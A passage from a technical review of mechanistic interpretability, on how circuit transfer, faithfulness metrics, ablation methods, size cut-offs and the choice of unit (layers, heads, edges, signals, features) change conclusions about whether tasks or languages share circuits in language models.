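| SVA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits transfer almost perfectly, with ratios of 1.02 and 0.93, and their edge IoU was also relatively high, which supports the view that changing the notation leaves most of the circuit in place. But the spelling circuit also scores 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the digit circuit's 0.60, although its own task needs no calculation. So some of the transfer between digits and words could come from edges that handle numbers and operators in general. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit above 0.85 faithfulness instead of the top 2.5% of edges, transfer from the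 spelling circuits dropped. They suspect that the fixed size had included edges that spelling doesn't need.

Across the ten tasks, the linguistic and arithmetic circuits had low overlap and mostly transferred poorly. This was true even for two parsing tasks designed to be as similar as possible: finding the first term to calculate in an expression, and finding the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence parsing circuit scored 0.69 on the sentence task, and the arithmetic parsing circuit scored 0.14. On the arithmetic task, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.57 and the sentence circuit scored 0.18.

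Transfer scores need unrelated tasks as controls, just as overlap scores do. The circuits for agreement, gendered pronouns and categories are unrelated to arithmetic parsing, yet they scored 0.31 to 0.35 on that task, so a score of 0.35 there would not be evidence of shared parsing. Dividing a transfer score by the score of the task's own circuit is even more misleading when that circuit is weak. In Gemma-2-2B, the arithmetic parsing circuit scored only 0.24 on its own task and the category circuit scored 0.26, so the ratio looks like perfect transfer between two unrelated tasks. Kisako and colleagues warn about such cases and publish the undivided scores, so readers can easily spot them.

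Transfer shows that a circuit is enough for another condition when everything else is ablated, but the intact model may not rely on it there. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined how far intact models use the digit circuit in other formats. They gave 13 models addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The digit circuit was the top 1% of MLP neurons on problems in digits.

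| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap between their English and digit circuits tended to be more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The relationship was weaker in Spanish (0.58) and not significant in Italian (0.47). For individual problems, de Varda and colleagues added up the importance scores of the digit circuit's neurons. The model almost always got a problem in words wrong when this sum was low, and it did better but still often failed when the sum was high. This pattern is consistent with the digit circuit being necessary but not sufficient, since the model also has to read the number words and answer in them. Noise may also contribute, because the importance scores may be less reliable in a language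 where the model mostly fails.

### One circuit from pooled data

A researcher could also pool English and French prompts, find one circuit and check that it is faithful in both languages. This wouldn't show that the languages share a circuit, because the pooled circuit may combine edges that matter for only one of them. In the mixed circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges were in both of the separate circuits, 70% were in only one and 2% were in neither.

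The same thing happened with other tasks. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on pooled data scored 0.63 on both. The mixture doesn't have to be even. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the pooled circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone.

Pooling doesn't always produce a combined circuit. When Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG on addition and entity binding, the pooled circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on binding, so it had mostly captured addition. A single faithfulness score for the pooled data could hide this failure, which is a good reason to report faithfulness separately for each condition.

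As a remedy, they propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99% of the total score. They then compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and apply k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar points, without using information about which task or variant a prompt came from. Finally, they find a circuit for each group.

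Clustering worked well for mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the results were less convincing. For the seven pairs with two-way failure, the groups largely matched the variants, but Rai and colleagues had specified the number of groups. When the algorithm set the number, it typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. The circuits from the groups showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

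Prompts in different groups also don't necessarily use different mechanisms. In Llama, clustering perfectly separated sums written in digits from sums written in words, although each format's circuit works almost equally well on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test by running one group's circuit on another group's prompts.

### Interpreting each outcome

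Two-way transfer supports the claim that each condition's circuit is sufficient for the other condition. If unrelated circuits of the same size do much worse, the transfer also suggests that the conditions share something specific to the task. This control matters because Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share many components. Two-way transfer can also come from redundancy, if each circuit happens to include the routes that both conditions use. Pooling data within one condition could cause this, for example if the English prompts mix two kinds of sentence.

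When transfer is high in both directions, low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the edges specific to one frequency range also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

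They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from memory, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that copying and recall relied on different components. The tests detected differences in both structure and function in these models. A study of two languages could include a similar positive control, since without one, a finding of no difference might only mean that the test is too weak.

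One-way transfer may mean that the two conditions share a mechanism but one needs extra steps. For example, a circuit for three names may contain everything needed for two, while the two-name circuit lacks a step. One-way transfer may also mean that different mechanisms partly overlap, or that one circuit is larger or better than the other. Repeating the test at several circuit sizes, and with circuits from new samples, would help rule out the last explanation. If the French circuit then still works in English but the English circuit fails in French, the researcher can look for what else French needs instead of concluding that the languages have separate circuits.

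Failure in both directions shows that each circuit lacks something the other condition needs. The missing part might be an entire mechanism or a single edge whose importance the search underestimated. Researchers can distinguish these cases by adding edges from the French circuit to the English one in order of importance and measuring faithfulness on French after each addition. If a few edges restore most of the faithfulness, the circuits differ in a small part that researchers can examine. If faithfulness returns only after most of the French circuit has been added, the case for separate mechanisms is much stronger, especially if English circuits from new samples fail in the same way.

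## How faithfulness scores and thresholds decide the verdict

Every transfer test depends on faithfulness scores, which depend on both the circuit and how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same. It then retests the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

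### What replaces the ablated activations

Researchers usually replace an activation with zeros, with its mean over a set of prompts, or with its value on the corrupted prompt. Using zeros removes all the information the activation carried, while the other two methods remove only what varies between prompts.

The replacement value therefore helps define the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if an IOI circuit should include the parts that make the model output a name at all, and means if it should include only the parts that make that name the right one. The choice also affects comparisons between languages. If the replacement values are means over corrupted French prompts, the ablated parts still carry the information that the text is French and that a name comes next. An English circuit could then pass the test on French prompts without containing anything that handles French,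 whereas it might fail with zeros.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt, so replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros, however, breaks the model. An earlier study had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit and found that three search methods based on corrupted prompts made mistakes. Two of the methods ablated nodes, so Miller and colleagues adapted them to ablate edges like the third. They then compared the results with the circuit that corrupted-prompt ablation requires, and all three matched it perfectly.

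Ablating with means can also give different results from ablating with corrupted-prompt values. On IOI, Miller and colleagues got systematically higher scores with means, although the difference was significant only when they ablated nodes. Hanna and colleagues expected the two methods to give similar results. A task about which of three sports an athlete plays suggests one reason for the difference. When the whole model was ablated, accuracy was about 33% with means, the level of random guessing, and 0% with corrupted-prompt values, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. A circuit tested with corrupted-prompt values therefore has to overcome a push towards the wrong answer that is absent with mean ablation.

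Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the replacement changes which of two circuits looks better. They took known circuits and randomly swapped some of their components for others, keeping the size fixed. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On separate prompts, they then checked how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for greater-than, a valid one. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second test. The percentages of misranked pairs were:

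| Task | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The comparison favours the first column because the second test always used values from other prompts. Some of the misrankings in the other columns are therefore disagreements between two kinds of ablation and don't show which is right. But the first column also has misrankings, and among circuits from four real search methods, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked even with values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute the problem partly to what they call context distortion, in which the circuit's components receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed.

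The search and the test should at least use the same kind of replacement values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested every circuit with values from corrupted prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits that were also found with corrupted-prompt values had an average error of 0.03, while those found with means had an average error of 0.29. If one language has good corrupted prompts and another has to use means, the second language's circuit is at a disadvantage.

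### Nodes, edges and positions

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This leaves every connection between the remaining nodes in place, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose. The median was well above 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, the test that best matches the original description.

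Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite effect on their sequence-copying task, where keeping all the outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes made accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the edges the search had selected. Extra edges can evidently help or hurt, depending on what they carry. A node-level test could therefore make an English circuit appear to work in French when its accuracy there comes mostly from edges outside the circuit.

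Faithfulness scores also depend on how the test handles token positions. On IOI, scores were consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ignored the positions in the circuit's description and treated each component as in or out of the circuit at every position. On the Python documentation task, scores were low when they used the specified positions, which suggests that the circuit also performs important computation at positions its description leaves out.

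### When the ablation supplies the answer

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case in which ablation made a circuit appear to generalise. They started from prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and added "Mary was happy" in the middle. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that rules out the repeated name should have no answer left. In a third version, "Mary" occurs three times. They ran the original IOI circuit on all three, with mean ablation, and divided its logit difference by the full model's:

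| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit does not, because its duplicate token heads receive information from only one position, the second "John". On standard prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so nothing important is missing. On the new prompts, the ablation also removes the paths from the second "Mary", so the heads can detect only that "John" is repeated, and the circuit rules out "John", the wrong answer, every time. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the circuit, it attends mainly to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject,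 and stress that the full model doesn't solve the task this way.

They then restored the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary", which took ten edges for the second prompt and 20 for the third. The circuits became worse at the task but matched the model more closely, with faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. Both contain all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, so their edge IoU with it is 0.92 and 0.85. High overlap was likely because the search started from the original circuit and looked for paths to add. However, the researchers also patched every head in the model and found that the same heads were the most important, which is good evidence that the model reuses the circuit's heads. The score of 1.29 is not good evidence of reuse, although it could easily be mistaken for a very successful transfer.

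A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. This can happen through the effect Nainani and colleagues found, or because the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing edges by signed instead of absolute scores would produce better-performing circuits because it would leave out such parts. Whichever the cause, the circuit fails to describe something the model does.

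Capping scores at 1 would hide these failures. Averaging can hide them too, since scores of 0.5 and 1.5 on two prompts average to a perfect 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, does not raise negative scores to 0, because they show that an intervention has pushed the model below its corrupted-prompt baseline.

### Dividing by a small gap

The output metric determines what counts as preserving the model's behaviour. A circuit that reduces the logit difference from 4.0 to 0.5 on every prompt still has perfect accuracy, but its faithfulness in logits is only 0.125 if the corrupted prompts have a logit difference of 0. Comparing whole output distributions avoids having to choose a pair of answers, but it makes the score sensitive to tokens unrelated to the task. The comparison can also fail numerically. Wu and colleagues found that Pythia-160M sometimes gives a token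 a probability of exactly zero after rounding, which makes the KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference, infinite.

Normalisation creates another problem when a model is much better at the task in one language than in another. In the made-up example below, a researcher tests an English circuit in both languages. The gap is the difference between the scores on clean and corrupted prompts.

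| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's gap, in logits | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Gap with only the circuit intact | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Shortfall | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Largest shortfall that passes an 85% cut-off | 0.60 | 0.075 |

The circuit falls short of the model by 0.4 logits in both languages, but it passes easily in English and fails badly in French. To pass in French, it would have to match the model eight times more closely. The clearest difference in the table is that the model prefers the right answer much less strongly in French, but the researcher might conclude that French has a different mechanism. Dividing by the French circuit's own faithfulness doesn't necessarily help. If that circuit falls short by 0.1 logits, it scores 0.80, and the transfer from English to French is 0.20/0.80, or just 0.25.

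*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead reports the difference between the model's and the circuit's scores, without dividing. This can make a poor circuit look good when the full model's gap is small. A circuit that recovered nothing in French would fall short by only 0.5 logits, which looks almost as good as a shortfall of 0.4. Readers need both the ratio and the full model's gap to tell a weak behaviour from a poor circuit.

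### Extreme scores on single prompts

The gap also varies between prompts within one language. On IOI, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They took the wide variation as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that most of this variation is harmless.

Error here is the distance between faithfulness and 1. In GPT-2 small, one SVA prompt consisted of two plural nouns joined by "from", as in "The teachers from the parents". The circuit for this prompt had an error of 0.267 with 31 edges, but the error rose to about 80 with more edges. Each prompt had its own circuit search, so edges chosen to suit other prompts can't explain the rise.

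An error of 80 can come from a small denominator even when the circuit behaves much like the model. The score here is a difference between two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's score and the model's can differ by at most 2. For the error to reach 80, the gap in the denominator has to be 0.025 or smaller. Across prompts, Wu and colleagues found that the error tended to be larger where the gap was smaller, even though the difference before division tended to be smaller there too.

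This doesn't fully explain why circuits with the same number of edges do relatively worse on prompts with small gaps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. The most important edges contribute much more on a prompt with a large gap than on one with a small gap, while the many minor edges contribute about the same on both. The table above could describe two such prompts. The circuit's edges contribute 3.6 logits on one and 0.1 on the other, while the edges outside it contribute 0.4 on both. The omitted edges therefore make up 10% of the behaviour on the first prompt and 80% on the second.

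The good result with 31 edges may be a coincidence, because a small circuit can match the model on one prompt yet respond quite differently to other inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a "pessimistic" error, which gives each circuit size the worst error found at that size or any larger one. By this measure, the 31-edge circuit's error is also about 80. The measure makes trends easier to see, but a single bad result at a large size counts against every smaller circuit.

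Wu and colleagues' account is convincing for the most extreme scores. The correlations mostly held for IOI and SVA in two small models, with more exceptions on greater-than. The account is less reassuring for moderately low scores, because selective contribution scaling also implies that edges outside the circuit produce a larger share of the behaviour when the gap is small. A faithfulness of 0.20 in French might reflect this shift without any change in the mechanism. Wu and colleagues compared English prompts within a template, so it is unknown whether their account extends to differences between languages. One test would be to select English prompts on which the model's gap is as small as it is in French. If the English circuit also scores about 0.20 on those, the low French score is weak evidence of anything specific to French.

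The order of averaging and dividing determines how much these prompts affect the result. For the two columns in the table, averaging first gives (3.6 + 0.1)/(4.0 + 0.5), or 0.82. Dividing first and then averaging gives (0.90 + 0.20)/2, or 0.55. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues instead got substantially higher scores by dividing first, probably because some prompts had enormous scores. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging first. Search methods also add up edge scores over prompts before choosing a circuit, so prompts with small gaps have less influence. This works when only some prompts have small gaps, but it can't correct for a language in which nearly all of them do.

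### Cut-offs and circuit size

Many studies define a task's circuit as the smallest one that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges. Rai and colleagues describe 80% or more as the usual target, and 90% would be just as defensible. These thresholds are conventions, and no experiment has shown that a circuit captures a mechanism at 85% faithfulness but not at 84%.

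The choice still matters for overlap, because it sets the sizes of the circuits, and the IoU can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. Imagine that faithfulness rises steadily with size in English but levels off for a while at 0.84 in French:

| Cut-off | Edges needed in English | Edges needed in French | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| 85% | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
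| 90% | 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |

The two circuits could be nearly identical at a cut-off of 80% but will look mostly different at 85%, even though the model and the ranking of its edges are the same. A language the model handles poorly is especially likely to need a large circuit, because the same percentage allows it a smaller shortfall in logits.

Sometimes no circuit of reasonable size meets the faithfulness threshold. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of single-prompt circuits, the mean error for IOI in GPT-2 small was still above their limit of 0.2 at 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model. They used that size, so the IoUs for this task come from circuits that missed the standard applied to the other tasks.

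Later benchmarks moved away from single cut-offs. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues pair each clean prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, score the output by logit difference, and measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, because the CPR measures how well a circuit performs and the CMD measures how closely it matches the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a competition for circuit-finding methods adopted both measures.

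These summaries were designed to compare search methods and are less useful for comparing two languages. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, far above the size of a typical circuit. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% onwards would have a CMD of only about 0.075, similar to what good methods scored on multiple-choice questions. Plotting both faithfulness curves, with the size axis stretched at the small end, and reporting the overlap at several sizes would be more informative for comparing languages.

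### Sufficient but not complete

A small circuit with a faithfulness of exactly 1 can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, but it may still contain more than one mechanism, as the pooled circuit for addition and entity binding did. It may also leave out parts that the intact model uses.

Completeness tests address the second problem by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines the two measures so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. A completeness score of 0 means that none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated.

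*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines both measures using mean ablation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a similar score called "kill", which is 1 if corrupting the circuit does as much damage as corrupting all the components under study.

The two kinds of test can give very different results when a model has more than one way to do the same job. In the earlier imaginary model, either head P or head Q can carry the subject's number. Suppose the English circuit contains only P, and the full model scores 3 on clean French prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. With only the English circuit intact, the score is still 3, so its faithfulness is 1. With only the English circuit corrupted, Q still carries the number and the score falls only to 2.4, so the kill score is (3 − 2.4)/6, or 0.10. The English circuit is therefore sufficient in French, but the model hardly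 depends on it there.

A low kill score doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the circuit. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate when the name movers are disabled, even though the intact model relies heavily on the name movers. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test of completeness, in which removing any subset of the circuit's parts should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Their circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample. For two languages, a more practical test is to corrupt the English and French circuits separately and then together. If French performance holds up when either circuit is corrupted alone but drops sharply when both are, the model has redundant routes for French. The different circuits found in the two languages may then reflect only which route the search found.

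## How the unit of analysis changes the verdict

Whether two conditions share a circuit also depends on the unit researchers use to describe it. Two circuits can match perfectly when described as lists of layers but have nothing in common when described by the signals that pass between heads.

### From layers to signals

Suppose a made-up model uses three heads for a task in English and three in French. Head 2.1 is head 1 in layer 2.

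| Unit | English circuit | French circuit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 | 1.00 |
| Heads | 2.1, 5.1, 9.3 | 2.1, 5.4, 9.3 | 0.50 |
| Edges | 2.1→5.1, 5.1→9.3, 2.1→9.3 | 2.1→5.4, 5.4→9.3, 2.1→9.3 | 0.20 |
| Edges and their signals | As above, with signal X on 2.1→9.3 | As above, with signal Y on 2.1→9.3 | 0.00 |

Two other units fall between edges and signals. One is an edge at a particular token position, which researchers can compare across languages only after matching the positions, for example by grouping tokens into spans. The other is a learned feature, a direction in the model's activations that a separately trained network identifies. Features don't fit neatly into the order, because one head can write many features and several heads can write the same one.

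Finer units usually lower the IoU, but they can also raise it. If English uses ten heads in layer 5 and one in layer 8, and French uses the same ten heads and one in layer 9, the IoU is 1/3 for layers and 10/12 for heads. However, two circuits with no layer in common can't have a head in common, and two circuits with identical heads must have identical layers.

### What makes a head attend

Franco, Rohr and colleagues, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the finest of these units. Their method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), looks for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token, the destination, to another, the source. The head first computes a score for the pair:

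score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the destination and the source, and Ω is the head's query–key matrix, which is fixed after training. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns the score into a sum:

score(d, s) = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Each term pairs a direction uₖ at the destination with a direction vₖ at the source, and σₖ is the strength of the pairing. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

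Suppose σ₁ is 2 and σ₂ is 1. In English, the destination vector has 3 units along u₁ and the source vector has 1 along v₁, so the score is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. In French, neither vector has a component along the first pair of directions, but the destination has 2 units along u₂ and the source has 3 along v₂, so the score is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The head attends equally to the same word in both languages, but it uses a different pair of directions in each.

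Since the residual stream is a sum of upstream outputs, ACC++ can divide the score among them. If head 2.1 supplies 2 of the 3 units along u₁ in English and an MLP layer supplies the other 1, the head contributes 4 to the score and the MLP layer contributes 2. Each pair of an upstream component and a direction is a candidate signal.

A head's attention to a token also depends on the scores of competing tokens, so a signal that raises every score equally has no effect. ACC++ therefore uses integrated gradients, the averaging idea behind EAP-IG, to estimate how much each candidate affects the final attention weight. It removes candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates are the signals. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly, or about 0.16 on a 16-token prompt. ACC++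 starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the search upstream, separately for destinations and sources.

The method needs no corrupted prompt or patching, and most of its signals use a single direction. It explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. To check whether the signals matter, Franco and colleagues intervened on them and found that this affected IOI performance more than intervening on random signals.

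### The order of two names

The researchers wrote IOI prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, and traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edge–direction pairs, measured the distance between circuits as 1 − IoU, and grouped the closest ones.

GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, depending on whether the prompt mentioned the recipient or the giver first, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that mostly followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not cluster sharply by either property. The divisions tended to be clearer for edges than for nodes, and clearer still for edge–direction pairs.

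Head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, appears in both clusters. Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit in each cluster, added up the signals arriving at the head, and computed the cosine similarity of the two sums. The similarity was negative for the destination signals and near zero for the source signals. If the destination and source signals had both only reversed sign, their product, and so the attention score, would be unchanged, as in the earlier made-up model that reverses its code on bulleted lists. The near-zero similarity at the source suggests a more substantial difference.

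In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". If the recipient comes first instead, head 9.9 relies on broader cues about parallel structure. The labels are only suggestive, and this one comes from text such as "IRS-1 and IRS-2" and computer code with variables named X and Y. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals had a label that matched their strongest examples significantly more often than random text.

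Comparing signals can also reveal a similarity that comparing heads would miss. The signals that head 3.2 received in the giver-first circuit closely matched those that head 4.7 received in the recipient-first circuit, so the two heads may do similar work.

The comparison for head 9.9 uses one prompt from each cluster, and those prompts differ in wording and names as well as name order. Comparing two prompts with the same name order would show how much of the dissimilarity comes from the order. Prompts in different clusters don't always have very different mechanisms. Pythia's circuits for "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station" came from different clusters but were highly similar. One difference was that head 4.5 acted an extra time in the "commuting" prompt, perhaps to distinguish that prompt's two instances of "to".

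Circuit transfer could miss a change in signal, because an edge mask lets any signal through the edges it keeps. In Rai and colleagues' test of the same two name orders, the recipient-first circuit did almost as well on giver-first prompts as on recipient-first ones. This result is compatible with head 9.9 finding the name in a different way there.

### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues then traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found for heads in English and Chinese.

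At the level of signals, mGPT's circuits clustered first by name order and then by language within each order. Changing the name order therefore altered its circuits more than translating the prompt did. The languages share some signals, while others are specific to one language. Gemma-2 2B reused components in the same way, but its circuits clustered by language, not by name order.

Some of the language-specific signals may reflect the grammar of these particular sentences. The Spanish prompts add the pronoun "le" before the verb, and the French ones use a two-word past tense ("a donné"). The names also differ, because the researchers chose natural ones for each language.

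In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with their syntactic distance and 0.88 with their distance in the language family tree. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. These are high, but four languages form only six pairs, three that include English and three between Romance languages. Almost any measure that sets English apart would therefore correlate strongly with linguistic distance here. A significance test that shuffles the language labels also has little power, because four labels can be arranged in only 24 ways. Spanish and Portuguese circuits did mix more than those of other languages, which hints at a finer relationship than the split between English and the Romance languages. Franco and colleagues also describe the multilingual results as suggestive.

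### Features shared by translations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept.

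*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* measures sharing between languages using paragraphs on many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. It records every feature active anywhere in each version and computes the intersection over union (IoU) of these sets for every layer and pair of languages. The baseline is the IoU for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The same model could therefore be judged language-specific or multilingual, depending on which layer is compared.

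Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs whose languages don't share an alphabet. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the larger model shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller one. But each model needs its own set of features, so some of the difference could come from how well each set fits its model.

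Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the IoU between translations rises as the samples get longer. This may be because stray activations, or features for things like position in the text, dominate the score, or because the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. To distinguish these explanations, they compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences in translations, but less in unrelated texts. This favours the second explanation, though they present the work as preliminary. Under either explanation, comparing short prompts in one format with long prompts in another requires a baseline for each length.

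Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated the effects of script, wording and language. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic script in everyday use, and software can convert one exactly into the other. Karne compared the features active at the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B:

| What differs between the two texts | Mean IoU over all layers |
|---|---|
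| Script (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and Russian) | 0.13 |

Changing the script has little effect here, but Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found a large one. They compared the features for languages such as Hindi written in the Latin alphabet with those for the same languages in their native script. The two sets were almost disjoint, with IoUs typically below 0.3.

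Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that fire mainly for one language. Their rule excludes a feature for "small" that works in every language, and favours features that respond to a language's letters or common words. Their result therefore concerns how the model marks a language more than how it represents meaning. Hindi that software has converted to Latin letters may also be less familiar to a model than Serbian in either of its scripts. Researchers who look for grammatical concepts instead find much more sharing. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identifies features for such concepts that work across very different languages.

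Verma and colleagues also compared features with individual MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Neuron overlap between scripts rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while feature overlap stayed low in every layer. A researcher who looked only at neurons would see a partial convergence that doesn't appear in the features.

### Swapping features between languages

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a single computation in detail by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and graphing the features that led to each answer. The graphs had a similar structure, in which features for smallness and for opposites led to a feature for largeness, and separate features tracked the language of the answer.

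The researchers grouped related features and treated some groups as multilingual. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed features with little influence on the answer. The shared proportion is 74% if a feature only has to be active and 37% if it has to be influential. Both figures leave out the groups the researchers considered language-specific.

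They then tested what the features do by swapping them:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Word:** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
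- **Language:** They replaced the early features that detect one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These swaps are much stronger evidence of shared function than the overlap figures, because features found in English had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which Lindsey and colleagues call unnatural. The swap began to work at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times normal.

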